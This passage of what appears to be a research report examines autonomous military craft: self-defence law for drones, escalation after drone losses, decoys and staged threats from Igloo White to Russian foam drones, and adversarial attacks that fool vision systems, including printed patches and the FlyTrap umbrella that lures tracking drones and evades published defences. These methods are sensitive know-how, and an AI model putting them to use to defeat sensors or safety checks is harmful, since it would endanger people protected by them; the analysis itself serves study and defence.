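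An admiral could fairly object that H is larger than the price of one boat, since an opponent who gets away with one seizure will attempt others. What Iran's chief of staff said strengthens this objection. It supports responding to seizures, but it supports lethal force only if the craft a shot would save are worth more than the lives and the risk of war.

### Whose self-defence it is

Article 51 of the UN Charter gives the right of self-defence to states that suffer an armed attack, and the American standing rules give unit commanders the right and the duty to defend their units. An uncrewed craft has no such right itself, so it can fire in self-defence only on behalf of its state or its commander. Lawyers dispute whether an attack on the craft alone is enough to justify force.

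In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys describes a disagreement over whether an attack that damages only property can justify force in self-defense. Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons, imagines two autonomous aircraft fighting far from any people, so that only property is harmed. She argues that American law does not allow lethal force to protect property. Leys replies that a country's criminal law does not govern fighting between states. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, assumes that an attack on "property or persons" can count as an armed attack. Leys notes that the manual does not explain this assumption, and that another passage in it may imply that an attack has to be capable of injuring someone.

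Leys does not claim to settle the question, but he points out that states use robots partly because losing one is less serious than losing a soldier, so they can hardly treat the two losses as equal when they want to shoot back. He thinks the law on proportionality may require a machine to hold fire if an attack threatens only the machine and returning fire would endanger people.

Lawyers also disagree about how serious an attack must be before a state may use force in self-defence. William Biggerstaff, a US military lawyer, reviews the positions in the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* (2023). The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, though it has left open whether mining a single military vessel could qualify. The United States recognises no such threshold for deadly force. William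 Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that a high threshold encourages states to launch a series of small attacks in the hope that nobody will be legally allowed to respond with force.

Taft's argument fits the seizures fairly well, since each was too small to fight over and Iran promised more. But he was writing about deadly force, and towing away an empty boat does not endanger anyone. A later legal adviser, Harold Koh, went further, saying that the right of self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force. Even on that broad view, the response must be proportionate, so a Saildrone could not necessarily shoot the sailors holding the tow line lawfully.

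The Black Sea collision is harder to classify. In the Just Security analysis, Schmitt concludes that the Russians almost certainly broke their duty to fly with due regard for other aircraft. He thinks they may also have used force unlawfully, because they were reckless, but not that this amounted to an armed attack by the court's standard. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, thinks Russia's actions were within the laws of armed conflict, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Russia's argument about its declared zone is weaker, because neutral aircraft do not become lawful targets merely by entering such a zone, as a legal expert writes in The Conversation.

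Schmitt adds that even if the collision was an armed attack, it was over, and force used afterwards would be retaliation. The United States could instead demand compensation and take countermeasures short of force until Russia paid. This is a serious problem for an armed drone under a rule on hostile acts, because the act that allows it to fire may also end the attack. A seizure, by contrast, continues for as long as the opponent holds the craft, which leaves the owner hours to respond lawfully.

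The case for force is much stronger when a craft is protecting people. In October 2023 an armed Turkish drone flew towards American troops in Syria, shortly after Turkish drones had bombed Kurdish forces nearby. The Americans made about a dozen calls to Turkish officers, warned that they would act in self-defence, and shot the drone down with an F-16 when it came within 550 yards. Biggerstaff considers this lawful but accepts that others might disagree. Because the self-defence argument rests on the danger to the troops, it would have been much the same if an autonomous aircraft had been guarding them instead of the F-16.

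Leys finds little support in international law for excusing a state whose machine fires by mistake, even if the state reasonably believed it was under attack. He expects some governments would blame a technical fault or deny that the machine's action was theirs, which might calm a crisis but would leave the victims with nobody to hold responsible.

### How states react to losing a drone

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studies whether losing a drone provokes a state less than losing a crewed aircraft. The paper begins with two incidents from 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

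Two incidents can differ in many ways, so he ran wargames in which only the aircraft changed. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between two invented countries. One side's missile had destroyed an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams, the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. For the other three, it was an MC-12, and its four crew members died.

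All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams' plans included diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, a show of force, moving later flights further from the border and sending fighters to escort them.

Lin-Greenberg does not draw statistical conclusions from so few games. Still, if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that those three were exactly the teams that lost a crew. He reports that a survey experiment he ran with military officers also supported the findings.

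The teams' discussions fitted Lin-Greenberg's theory less well, because he expected teams that lost a drone to say little about looking weak, and three of the four raised it. They seem to have worried about their reputation but still decided that losing a machine did not justify a strike. One of them threatened to use force if it happened again, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a harsher response.

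These results come from Americans reacting to a missile. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way, which the games could not show. A seizure without a shot is presumably less provocative than a shootdown, and the American response to the real incidents was restrained. After Iran shot down a $130 million Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

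This restraint helps to prevent wars, but it also makes drones attractive targets. Space Daily's account of Lin-Greenberg's later book quotes him as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". States send them on missions they might not risk with a crew, and rivals can attack the drones at less risk.

Arming the drone and letting it defend itself could remove the restraint. If an MQ-9 shot down a Su-27 to protect its propeller, Russia would have lost a pilot. Russian officers would then be closer to the position of the three teams that recommended strikes than to that of the four that did not. The deploying force would have risked a crisis over a crewed aircraft to avoid a smaller one over a drone.

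### Graded responses and other countermeasures

Leys proposes that swarms of autonomous weapons should take the first hit before firing back, unless waiting would endanger human life. In his example, a swarm patrolling a disputed border calculates that an incoming missile will destroy 5 to 10% of its aircraft. The aircraft may evade the missile but may not attack it, and they may attack its launcher only after the missile has exploded. He argues that this reduces the risk of firing by mistake, and that an actual attack is better evidence than a predicted one.

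The rule is sensible for a large swarm of cheap drones. It suits a single MQ-9 less well, because the first blow may destroy the only aircraft. The rule also assumes that there will be a blow, but an opponent could tow the swarm's drones away one at a time, and the rule does not make clear whether the rest could ever respond to that. A force would need to add measures for hostile behaviour that causes no damage.

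Warnings are the easiest of these measures to use. The Chinese ignored the Bowditch's radio messages, probably because they had no reason to think that an unarmed survey ship would do anything more. A machine known never to fire to protect property has the same weakness. It can still record its warning and the other side's reaction, which helps a commander judge intent later. Warning shots are taken more seriously, but an opponent may treat them as an attack or use them as propaganda. Iran called American warning shots in May 2021 "provocative".

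Evasion avoids that risk. In August 2023 Russia said that an MQ-9 over the Black Sea had turned back as a Su-30 fighter approached, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s Defence Ministry intercepts US drone over Black Sea waters* (2023). If the drone turned back because of the fighter, it stayed safe but gave up its mission, and the Russians got what they wanted without touching it. A force that always evades lets its opponent decide where its drones may go. A Saildrone is less able to evade, because a small sailing craft cannot outrun a frigate.

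Non-lethal force could give an uncrewed boat some options between a warning and a shot. The boat might use loud noise, bright light or a jet of water to make it hard for sailors to attach a line. These measures would probably only delay a determined crew, but a delay is valuable if help is on the way. They can also injure people, so a designer would still need to limit when the craft may use them.

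Crewed ships have the best record in these incidents. The Thunderbolt and its helicopter got a Saildrone back in about four hours, and the destroyers recovered the other two by the next morning, all without live fire. But their presence nearby did not prevent the seizures. The Fifth Fleet patrols about 2.5 million square miles of water, so it cannot place a ship beside every drone, and doing so would defeat much of the purpose of using drones. An escort also puts people back within the opponent's reach, which makes a defensive shot easier to justify and a collision far more dangerous.

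Protection against tampering reduces what an opponent gains by seizing a craft. According to the Navy, the Saildrones used commercially available equipment and stored no sensitive information, so losing their cameras did little harm. An armed craft would be less expendable, because an opponent who captured it could study its weapons and the software containing its rules. Disabling the weapons and erasing the software would again be safer than the self-destruction in Musandu's rules, which could kill the sailors hauling the craft aboard and turn a theft into a much larger crisis.

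Referring decisions to a human suits seizures because they are slow. The Saildrone incidents lasted 4 and 18 hours, long enough for an operator to notice, call a lawyer and send a ship. Referral suits collisions much less. Over the Black Sea, the first Russian pass disrupted the drone's video, and the second cut it off for about a minute. An operator would have lost the picture just when they had to decide what the drone should do. An uncrewed craft therefore needs a default response for when it cannot reach anyone, and if only the craft is at stake, the better default is to hold fire.

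Leys suggests two safeguards for a craft that has lost most of its communications. A low-bandwidth signal, such as very-low-frequency radio to a submarine, could indicate whether its country is at war. If no confirmation of war arrived within a set period, such as 72 hours, the craft would stop hunting for targets and fire only in self-defence. An opponent could exploit this by jamming the signal and waiting for the craft to stop hunting. Leys accepts that risk because the craft could otherwise go on attacking ships after a ceasefire.

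He would also have an autonomous weapon send its data to a friendly system before it fires in anticipation of an attack. Sending data would be useful even for a craft that never fires. The Black Sea footage, for example, contradicted Russia's claim that its fighter jets had not touched the drone. A seized boat can provide the same kind of evidence only if it transmits the recording before the other side takes the camera.

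## Staged threats that make automated systems react

The uncrewed craft in the last section did not shoot back when an opponent seized or damaged them. A defence that reacts readily has the opposite weakness, because an opponent can trigger it with something that resembles an attack. The opponent may want to locate the defence, use up its ammunition, turn it towards the wrong place, or make its owner distrust it enough to switch it off. A decoy meant to misdirect the defender fails once he recognises it, but any decoy that draws a missile helps to use up his ammunition, even if he suspected it was a decoy.

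### Igloo White

From late 1967 to the end of 1972, the US Air Force used a network of sensors called Igloo White to direct bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads and paths through southern Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. The network cost about $1.7 billion to set up and $200 million a year to run, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty, 2005).

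Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) reports that aircraft dropped some 20,000 battery-powered sensors, in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive. Some hung in the trees and picked up sound, while others stuck in the ground like darts and detected vibration. Another type, the "people sniffer", reacted to sweat and urine.

The signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. Two IBM computers at the centre stored maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. As a convoy set off one sensor after another, the timing gave its direction and speed. If two sensors 500 metres apart went off a minute apart, the trucks were moving at 30 kilometres an hour and would be 2.5 kilometres further on in five minutes. Bombers needed at least about five minutes to arrive.

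In Igloo White, analysts studied the sensor signals and the Seventh Air Force in Saigon controlled the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But often nobody in the chain had seen a truck. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could identify only a zone, so aircraft covered the whole zone with area weapons. So anyone who could set off the sensors might have been able to choose where the bombs fell.

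Wind, thunder, rain and frogs set off the sensors by accident. The North Vietnamese added false alarms by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to fool the people sniffers. Nalty cites a North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, who believed his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft dived less steeply and the object seemed to fall more slowly. Soldiers who knew roughly where the sensors were could then destroy, avoid or deceive them.

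Recorded truck noise is the most famous of these tricks, but the evidence for it is thin. Nalty says only that the North Vietnamese could "perhaps" have used it. A trick that worked on one kind of sensor might have failed on another, because a recording would not have shaken the ground as a truck does, and an animal does not sound like an engine.

Deception is better documented with mines, the simplest automatic weapons in the campaign. General Thieu said that thrown rocks, or branches dragged on ropes, could easily clear one type with long triggers. A heavier American mine had a magnetic fuze, and the North Vietnamese could set it off harmlessly with chains or other metal. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, thought this mine had some value on roads, but only if aircraft mixed it with other mines or delayed-action bombs. This was an early way of adding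 a second kind of sensor, since metal alone would no longer clear the road.

The Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives figures of 6,000, 10,000 and 20,000 for the first three seasons, or about 36,000 in total. But North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, according to Nalty, or under 18,000 in all. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%, which would reduce the 36,000 to 9,000. Senate subcommittee staff said the latest year's total far exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam.

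The Air Force historian Eduard Mark is less skeptical of the claims. He finds that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matches the number the Air Force claimed, though he does not think this proves the claims. The figures for the early seasons are hard to reconcile with his view unless the North Vietnamese repaired many damaged trucks and the Americans counted them again, which is possible.

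Nobody can say how much of the gap was due to deception. Pilots overestimated damage for many reasons, and the published totals do not separate strikes that relied on sensors from the rest. Slay harshly criticized the night attacks that used sensor signals and radio navigation to target convoys, and doubted that anyone could prove they had destroyed a single truck. In the dark, a bomb dropped on an empty road would have produced the same flash as one that narrowly missed a convoy.

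Hiding probably helped the North Vietnamese more than staging false traffic did. The sensors covered only the roads the Americans knew about, and in 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected.

### The Bekaa Valley, June 1982

Israel's air force suffered badly from surface-to-air missiles in the 1973 war, when it lost 50 aircraft in three days. It spent the next nine years preparing a response. An account in *Airpower in 20th Century*, evidently by David Ivry, who commanded the air force in 1982, stresses that the response was a system of intelligence, communications, training and weapons.

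Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) recounts the operation using Ivry's recollections. Syria began moving missile batteries into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in April 1981 and had 19 there by 9 June 1982, three days after Israel invaded Lebanon. The Israeli cabinet approved an attack that morning, and it began at 2 p.m. Syria ordered its patrolling fighters to land so that its missile crews could shoot at anything that flew.

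Israel first sent in drones to make the crews switch on their radars. F-4 fighter-bombers then fired missiles that home in on radar signals. About 20 minutes into the attack, Syria sent its fighters back up, but Israeli jamming cut them off from their ground controllers, and Israeli pilots shot down about 26 of them within half an hour.

Ivry told the magazine that his aircraft destroyed all 19 batteries in two hours without a loss. Clary's *The Bekaa Valley* (1988), a study for the US Air Force's staff college, gives 17 of 19 in a ten-minute attack, and The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (2016) gives 15. *Airpower in 20th Century* suggests one reason the counts differ. When Ivry stopped the attack, his staff had two confirmations that each of 13 batteries was destroyed, but only one for each of the other six, which they regarded as "paralyzed". Estimates of Syrian aircraft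 losses range from 82 to 90, and even the lowest covers all the fighting up to a ceasefire two days later. Israel lost no aircraft in air combat.

The Israelis used the drones to make the radars transmit, because a missile that homes in on radar has nothing to follow when the radar is off. They had tracked the batteries all morning and already knew where each one was. Getting a radar to transmit at the right moment requires much better timing than locating it. The drones were only part of the reason the attack succeeded. The Israelis had also rehearsed for months against dummy sites in the Negev desert, and they used twice as much jamming and chaff (strips that clutter a radar screen) as their analysts had recommended.

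By the end, Ivry's staff were treating radar silence as a sign that the missiles were out of action, but a crew that had switched off its radar in fear would have been just as silent. That made little difference during the attack, because a battery without its radar could do little harm. It would have mattered if the crew had planned to turn it back on when the Israelis flew closer. Ivry's demand for two confirmations protected against this kind of feigned harmlessness. Two weeks later, a Syrian missile ambush brought down an F-4.

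The Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel developed after the war, automates the final step of the Bekaa attack. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals that match its stored profiles and dives on the source without an operator's approval. Because it relies on the radar signal alone, a transmitter that imitates a radar well enough can draw it away.

If a defender places four convincing false emitters around one real radar, a Harpy that picks at random among the five has a one in five chance of hitting the radar. If each Harpy destroys whatever it dives on, the attacker will need three on average to destroy the radar. The defender can also switch the radar off, but then can't use it to detect aircraft. A related Israeli munition, the Harop, carries a camera and lets an operator choose or abandon the target. This makes a bare transmitter less convincing but requires a data link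 that the defender can jam. False emitters also raise a legal problem, because someone has to be responsible for harm to civilians who live near them.

### Baiting with cheap drones: Project Flytrap

The US Army's Project Flytrap began as a way to defend against drones. (It is unrelated to a laboratory experiment of the same name, in which researchers used an umbrella to deceive drones.) According to the Department of War's *Defeating the Swarm* (2026), the project grew from trials of equipment for individual soldiers and small units in Germany and Poland in 2025. By May 2026 it had become an exercise in Lithuania, where a whole squadron tested more than 50 technologies against a live opposing force. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and they also practised attacking. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) reports that soldiers massed drones, sometimes tens at once, to pin down enemy forces.

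In October 2026, Colonel Timothy Price, whose 2nd Cavalry Regiment had led the exercise, described how such drones could deceive an enemy during a breach, the dangerous work of getting an attacking force through a minefield or similar obstacle. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive Its Enemies* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's plans.

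The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* describes two ideas from Price. The first is to fly small, expendable drones into a defended area to make the enemy turn on radars or start jamming. Higher headquarters can then locate the transmitters and strike them. This is the Bekaa method at a much lower cost, except that Price's drones would also help to find the defences.

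Price's second idea is to put decoy transmitters on uncrewed ground vehicles. Their signals would suggest that the force was preparing to break through at one point while the real breach took place at another. Price wanted the decoys to draw away the enemy's "eyes, resources, and time". The enemy has to believe that the attack will come at a particular place, so the decoys have to fit with everything else the enemy can detect. Price added that the real force would need to control its heat signatures and radio use.

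Both are concepts, and the Army has not announced a decoy programme to carry them out. Baiting works only if the defender reacts. If he learns that the first drones are harmless, he can leave his radars off and let them pass. To prevent this, the attacker has to make some of the drones dangerous, or at least put cameras on them, so that the defender also loses something by ignoring them.

Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi, in September 2026, offers some evidence that false signatures can help a real attack. According to War on the Rocks, a special unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps created a false picture of the battlefield before the corps retook the settlement of Nove, and its commander called deception a key factor. But Ukrainian forces had also struck Russian jammers and drone pilots, and the corps' deputy commander said its own electronic warfare had disrupted about 20,000 Russian drones,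 so it is hard to know what the false signatures achieved.

### Decoys in Russia's drone raids

Russia's decoys in the air are already in mass use. Since 2024 its raids on Ukraine have included the Gerbera, a foam drone, and the Parodiya, a wooden one. Both carry a lens that strengthens their radar reflection until they resemble an armed Shahed, the attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers. Media reports put the decoys at about half of the drones in a raid, and each costs less than $10,000, according to War on the Rocks. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. (On the ground, Russia's deceptions include painted trucks and mannequins.)

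A defender who knows that half the drones are harmless still has good reason to shoot at all of them. The threshold for an uncrewed craft that might kill the people seizing it was p > W / (W + H − E), where E was the cost of a correct shot. Against a drone raid, a shot at a decoy wastes one interceptor and a shot at an armed drone uses one up, so W and E are both the interceptor's price, C. The rule then becomes:

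p > C / H

Here p is the share of drones that are armed, and H is the damage an armed drone does if it gets through. If a missile costs $500,000 and an armed drone would do $5 million of damage, shooting is worthwhile when more than 10% of the drones are armed. Russia would have to send more than nine decoys for every armed drone before the defender would be better off holding fire, and holding fire would let the armed drones through too.

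Cheap interceptors change this calculation. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500. In a raid by 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, the decoys would cost Russia up to $500,000 in total. If each decoy took one shot to destroy, Ukraine would spend $25 million using missiles that cost $500,000 each, but about $125,000 using Stings, which could be less than Russia spent on building the decoys.

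Decoys use up interceptors as well as money. If 100 drones arrive, half of them decoys, and the defenders have 60 interceptors but cannot tell which drones are armed, 40 drones will get through, about 20 of them armed. If the defenders could identify every decoy, they would have enough interceptors for all 50 armed drones. A decoy can therefore do harm even when it costs more than the interceptor that destroys it.

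Decoys are less economical on the ground. A high-quality inflatable vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, while a simple attack drone costs about $400 without its explosive and special sensor. Making the enemy spend money on attack drones therefore doesn't justify the inflatable's price, but saving a real tank or opening a way through the defences may. The War on the Rocks writer, who founded a decoy company, admits that nobody has documented ground decoys cheap enough to exhaust the supply of such drones.

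### Making the owner switch it off

The most ambitious aim of staged threats is to make a defence useless without destroying any of it. If a sensor detects ten real intrusions in a month and an opponent stages another 190, only 5% of its alarms are genuine. A patrol that needs 15 minutes to check each alarm will spend 50 hours a month on checks, 47.5 of them on staged intrusions. The owner will be tempted to ignore alarms or raise the sensor's threshold, which would give a real intruder a better chance of getting through.

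US Army doctrine calls this the "cry-wolf" effect. In the week before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Americans received seven false reports of Japanese submarines in the area. Those reports were mistakes, but an opponent could deliberately cause the same kind of false alarms.

Igloo White lost its owners' confidence, but mainly because of what it had missed. After North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972, Representative Joseph Addabbo asked why Congress should pay for more sensors when they had failed to reveal that the enemy was coming. According to Nalty, an Air Force colonel replied that the sensors had recorded unusual traffic, but that knowing the number of trucks had not revealed the plan to invade. Congress withheld money for more sensors. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, doubted that sensors could distinguish friendly, enemy and neutral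 traffic during a ceasefire. The computers at Nakhon Phanom shut down at the end of the year, five months early.

Operators may also switch off a defence they trust completely. If a radar attracts a missile whenever it transmits, its crew has good reason to leave it off, however accurate it is. For the attacker, this is nearly as good as destroying the radar, at least until the crew is willing to transmit again.

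### When the response is automatic

People fall for staged threats too, as the Syrian radar crews did. Two soldiers holding a trench near Pokrovsk did the same in January 2025. The War on the Rocks writer, then fighting on the Ukrainian side, knew the Russians were listening to his unit's radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera revealed who held the position when it showed two men coming out of a bunker to search the trench, apparently with a prisoner.

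He proposes that similar deceptions would work on software that classifies targets, but says he has not observed this. Outsiders cannot see how such software reaches its decisions, so the success of the Russian decoys does not show whether they deceived a classifier, a radar operator or both. Some crews may simply have decided to shoot at everything.

Automation would make the reaction easier to predict. Suppose a radar switches on whenever an object comes within a fixed distance, and the opponent knows only that this distance is between 0 and 16 kilometres. If he flies a drone to 8 kilometres and turns it back, he learns which half of the range contains the trigger distance. Each further flight halves what is left, so after six flights he knows the distance to within 250 metres. This would work less well on human crews, whose reactions vary from night to night. A force can restore some uncertainty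 by varying the trigger distance at random, but then the radar will sometimes switch on later than it should.

A fast automated response also helps the deceiver. In Igloo White, at least a few minutes passed between a signal and a bomb, so an analyst had a chance to notice that a convoy was behaving strangely. If the same signal launches a weapon at once, nobody can call the weapon back. When several launchers rely on the same shared target data, a single false contact may draw fire from all of them, unless the software assigns one launcher to each target.

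Automatic systems also have some advantages here. Fear may have made it difficult for the Syrian crews to keep their radars off under a drone, but it doesn't affect software. Engineers can also retrain the software to recognise a decoy that has worked, once they have confirmed examples of the false signature. The War on the Rocks writer therefore expects a new decoy to work only briefly, though he has no measurements. An opponent can then change the decoy, perhaps faster than engineers can collect enough examples to retrain against it.

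### Replies and the time they take

Every response to a staged threat involves waiting for something, and the distance a real threat would cover in that time limits how long the wait can be. The delays below are only examples, and they assume a drone flying at 50 metres a second and a missile flying at 300.

| Reply | Delay | Drone travels | Missile travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor checks the target | 5 seconds | 250 m | 1.5 km |
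| Operator decides | 30 seconds | 1.5 km | 9 km |
| Aircraft goes to look | 5 minutes | 15 km | 90 km |

Emission discipline means transmitting as little as possible, so that an opponent has less chance to locate a radar or guide a missile by its signal. It also leaves the crew less time to respond. Suppose a radar could detect a target at 20 kilometres but stays off until passive sensors, which only receive, pick it up at 5. The response time drops from 400 seconds to 100 against the drone, and from 67 seconds to 17 against the missile. Moving the radar after each transmission also helps, but the radar cannot operate on the road. Soviet doctrine recommended both regular moves and dummy sites, advice the Syrians in the Bekaa neglected. Moving would have helped them less than it would have helped a force under only occasional surveillance, because Israeli drones were overhead all day.

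Cheap interceptors let a defender shoot without first deciding whether the target is real. They are the best answer to attacks meant to exhaust the defender's ammunition, but they don't hide the defence, and launching one may reveal its position. Interceptor drones are also much slower than missiles, so the crew has to launch them earlier. If one flies at 80 metres a second towards an attacking drone that is 13 kilometres away and approaching at 50 metres a second, they meet after 100 seconds, by which time the attacker is 5 kilometres closer. The defence still needs faster weapons for any drone the interceptors miss.

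Checking a target with a second kind of sensor makes deception harder because the opponent has to imitate two signals. The lens on a Gerbera, for example, imitates a Shahed's radar reflection but not the sound of its engine. Igloo White had the equipment for such checks, since its later sensors included microphones that analysts could switch on when they chose. Its most successful weapon against trucks, the AC-130 gunship, combined low-light television, infrared and a device that detected truck engines up to 10 miles away, so the crew could check a target before firing. But the gunship had to be close to the trail, and anti-aircraft missiles eventually drove it away from the busiest parts.

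Requiring a second sensor to agree can also make a weapon ignore real threats. Suppose a decoy always fools a radar but fools a camera only 10% of the time, and the camera misses 20% of real drones because of darkness or fog. A weapon that needs both to agree will ignore 90% of the decoys, but also one in five of the real drones that the radar detected. A sensible compromise is to let one sensor trigger minor responses, such as turning a camera or alerting a crew, and to require two for a shot. An opponent who only wants the defence to reveal itself will then learn less, provided the minor responses do not involve transmitting.

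Human release, in which a person must approve each shot, is most valuable when a mistaken shot could kill bystanders. It is much weaker against attacks meant to exhaust the defence. An operator who needs 10 seconds for each of 100 drones will take nearly 17 minutes, and the drones can fly 50 kilometres in that time. More operators would shorten the delay, but if they rely on the same radar picture the machine uses, they have little basis for overruling it.

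Ivry had better conditions for human judgement two weeks after the main attack, when Syria moved more missile batteries into Lebanon and they took shelter in villages. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Israeli drones tracked the batteries while he waited for them to move to less populated places. He believes his aircraft then destroyed three of the four. He could wait because the drones kept the batteries in view and because a battery on the move was not about to fire.

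## Experiments in deceiving machines and in detecting deception

Researchers running an experiment, unlike outsiders trying to judge Russia's decoys, know what was in front of the sensor and can see how the software interpreted it. Most published experiments test whether a machine can identify what it is looking at, and only a few test whether it can work out what an opponent intends to do.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

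The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, ran a programme called Squad X to help infantry squads notice threats using AI and robots. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes how some Marines beat one of the programme's systems. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to teach it to recognise people. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch it without setting it off. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider.

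The system detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two crept up under a cardboard box. Another held fir branches in front of him as he walked.

The source for the story is Phil Root, a DARPA official who told it to Scharre. His account is credible because he had managed Squad X and the story does not make his programme look good. DARPA (2019) also confirms that Squad X ran a field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms in California. But the story is still an anecdote. There seem to be no published figures on how often the system detected someone who simply walked up to it that day, and without them nobody can rule out that it was working badly for some other reason.

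Eight attempts is also a small sample. If they were independent, a system that caught 31% of such approaches would miss all eight about one time in 20. But the two Marines under the box approached together, and if the somersaulting pair also counts as one attempt, there were only six. The same system would miss all six about one time in nine.

Scharre blames "distributional shift", in which a model receives input unlike its training data. The system had learned from people walking, and nobody had somersaulted during the six days of training. He told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. More varied training data would probably have defeated these particular tricks, but the opponent still has the advantage of choosing his trick after training ends.

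The same confusion can also produce a false positive. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 sales demonstration in which a company was showing how well targeting software distinguished military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

### The turtle and the patch

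Unlike the Marines, who improvised, someone designing an adversarial input uses a model's responses to search for a pattern that makes it fail. The result can look meaningless to a person, or like an ordinary object with odd colouring.

Early adversarial images often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues overcame this by searching for colours that would fool a classifier on average across many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions. They picked "rifle" at random from the classifier's labels, 3D-printed a turtle coloured to be classified as one, and photographed it 100 times from different angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. It recognised an ordinary copy as a turtle every time.

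This would be a false positive for an armed machine. But the researchers had full access to the classifier, which an opponent might not have, and they printed only two objects. The second, a baseball designed to be mistaken for an espresso, was classified as one in 59 of 100 photos.

Two years later, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) produced a false negative in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person could hold in front of their body to hide from a detector. They first added it digitally to photographs in which the detector had already found people. The detector still found 26% of those people with the best patch and 87% with a patch of random noise, so covering part of the body explains only a small share of the effect.

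A printed version also worked "quite well" on video, but the researchers give no success rate. The person had to hold it in the right place, and it did not work well on detectors with a very different design. An opponent who does not know which detector a weapon uses would therefore have a much harder task than these researchers did.

### The FlyTrap umbrella

Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. The tracking software draws a box around the person in each frame, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, tested commercially available drones with umbrellas printed with patterns that made the software draw a smaller box. A smaller box normally means that the person has moved away, so the drones flew closer.

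The geometry is simple. If the drone starts at distance d₀, the umbrella is λ times the size of the person, and the box shrinks to a fraction r of the umbrella's size, the drone will stop at:

d = λ × r × d₀

With an umbrella as large as the person (λ = 1) and a box half the umbrella's size, a drone that starts 12 metres away will stop 6 metres away. If the box keeps shrinking, the drone will keep approaching.

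The team first tested four tracking models whose workings they knew. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand, starting from each of seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, until the box returned to its original size. Two patterns designed to keep working at close range brought the drone within half a metre every time, but four patterns without that feature never did.

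In all the trials, every pattern also brought the drone within 9 metres, the reach of a net gun, though some trials began inside that range.

The tests on commercial drones are more informative, because the team did not know how the drones' software worked. They made ten flights with each of three models. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres on six flights and within 6 metres on three, but never crashed. The much smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 follow from about 2 metres. The Neo crashed on six flights and the X1 on eight. In a separate demonstration, the team captured the Mini with a net gun.

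Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The cause of the failure is clearer, since a recording of the DJI controller's screen shows the tracking box locking on to a small part of the umbrella.

Only one of the team's patterns fooled the commercial drones. It happened to resemble a standing person and lacked the close-range feature. In tests across the four known models, patterns without the feature transferred better than patterns with it, scoring 13.1% against 4.0% on the team's measure. An opponent must therefore choose between a pattern that pulls one known drone all the way in and one that works moderately well on an unknown drone.

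The team also tested three published defences. PercepGuard checks whether the box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with that of a separate person detector and a model that estimates body pose. The team then redesigned the patterns to get past each defence. The table shows how often, on average, each defence raised an alarm.

| What the drone was tracking | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
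|---|---|---|
| A person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A person with an ordinary umbrella | No figure | 66.3% |
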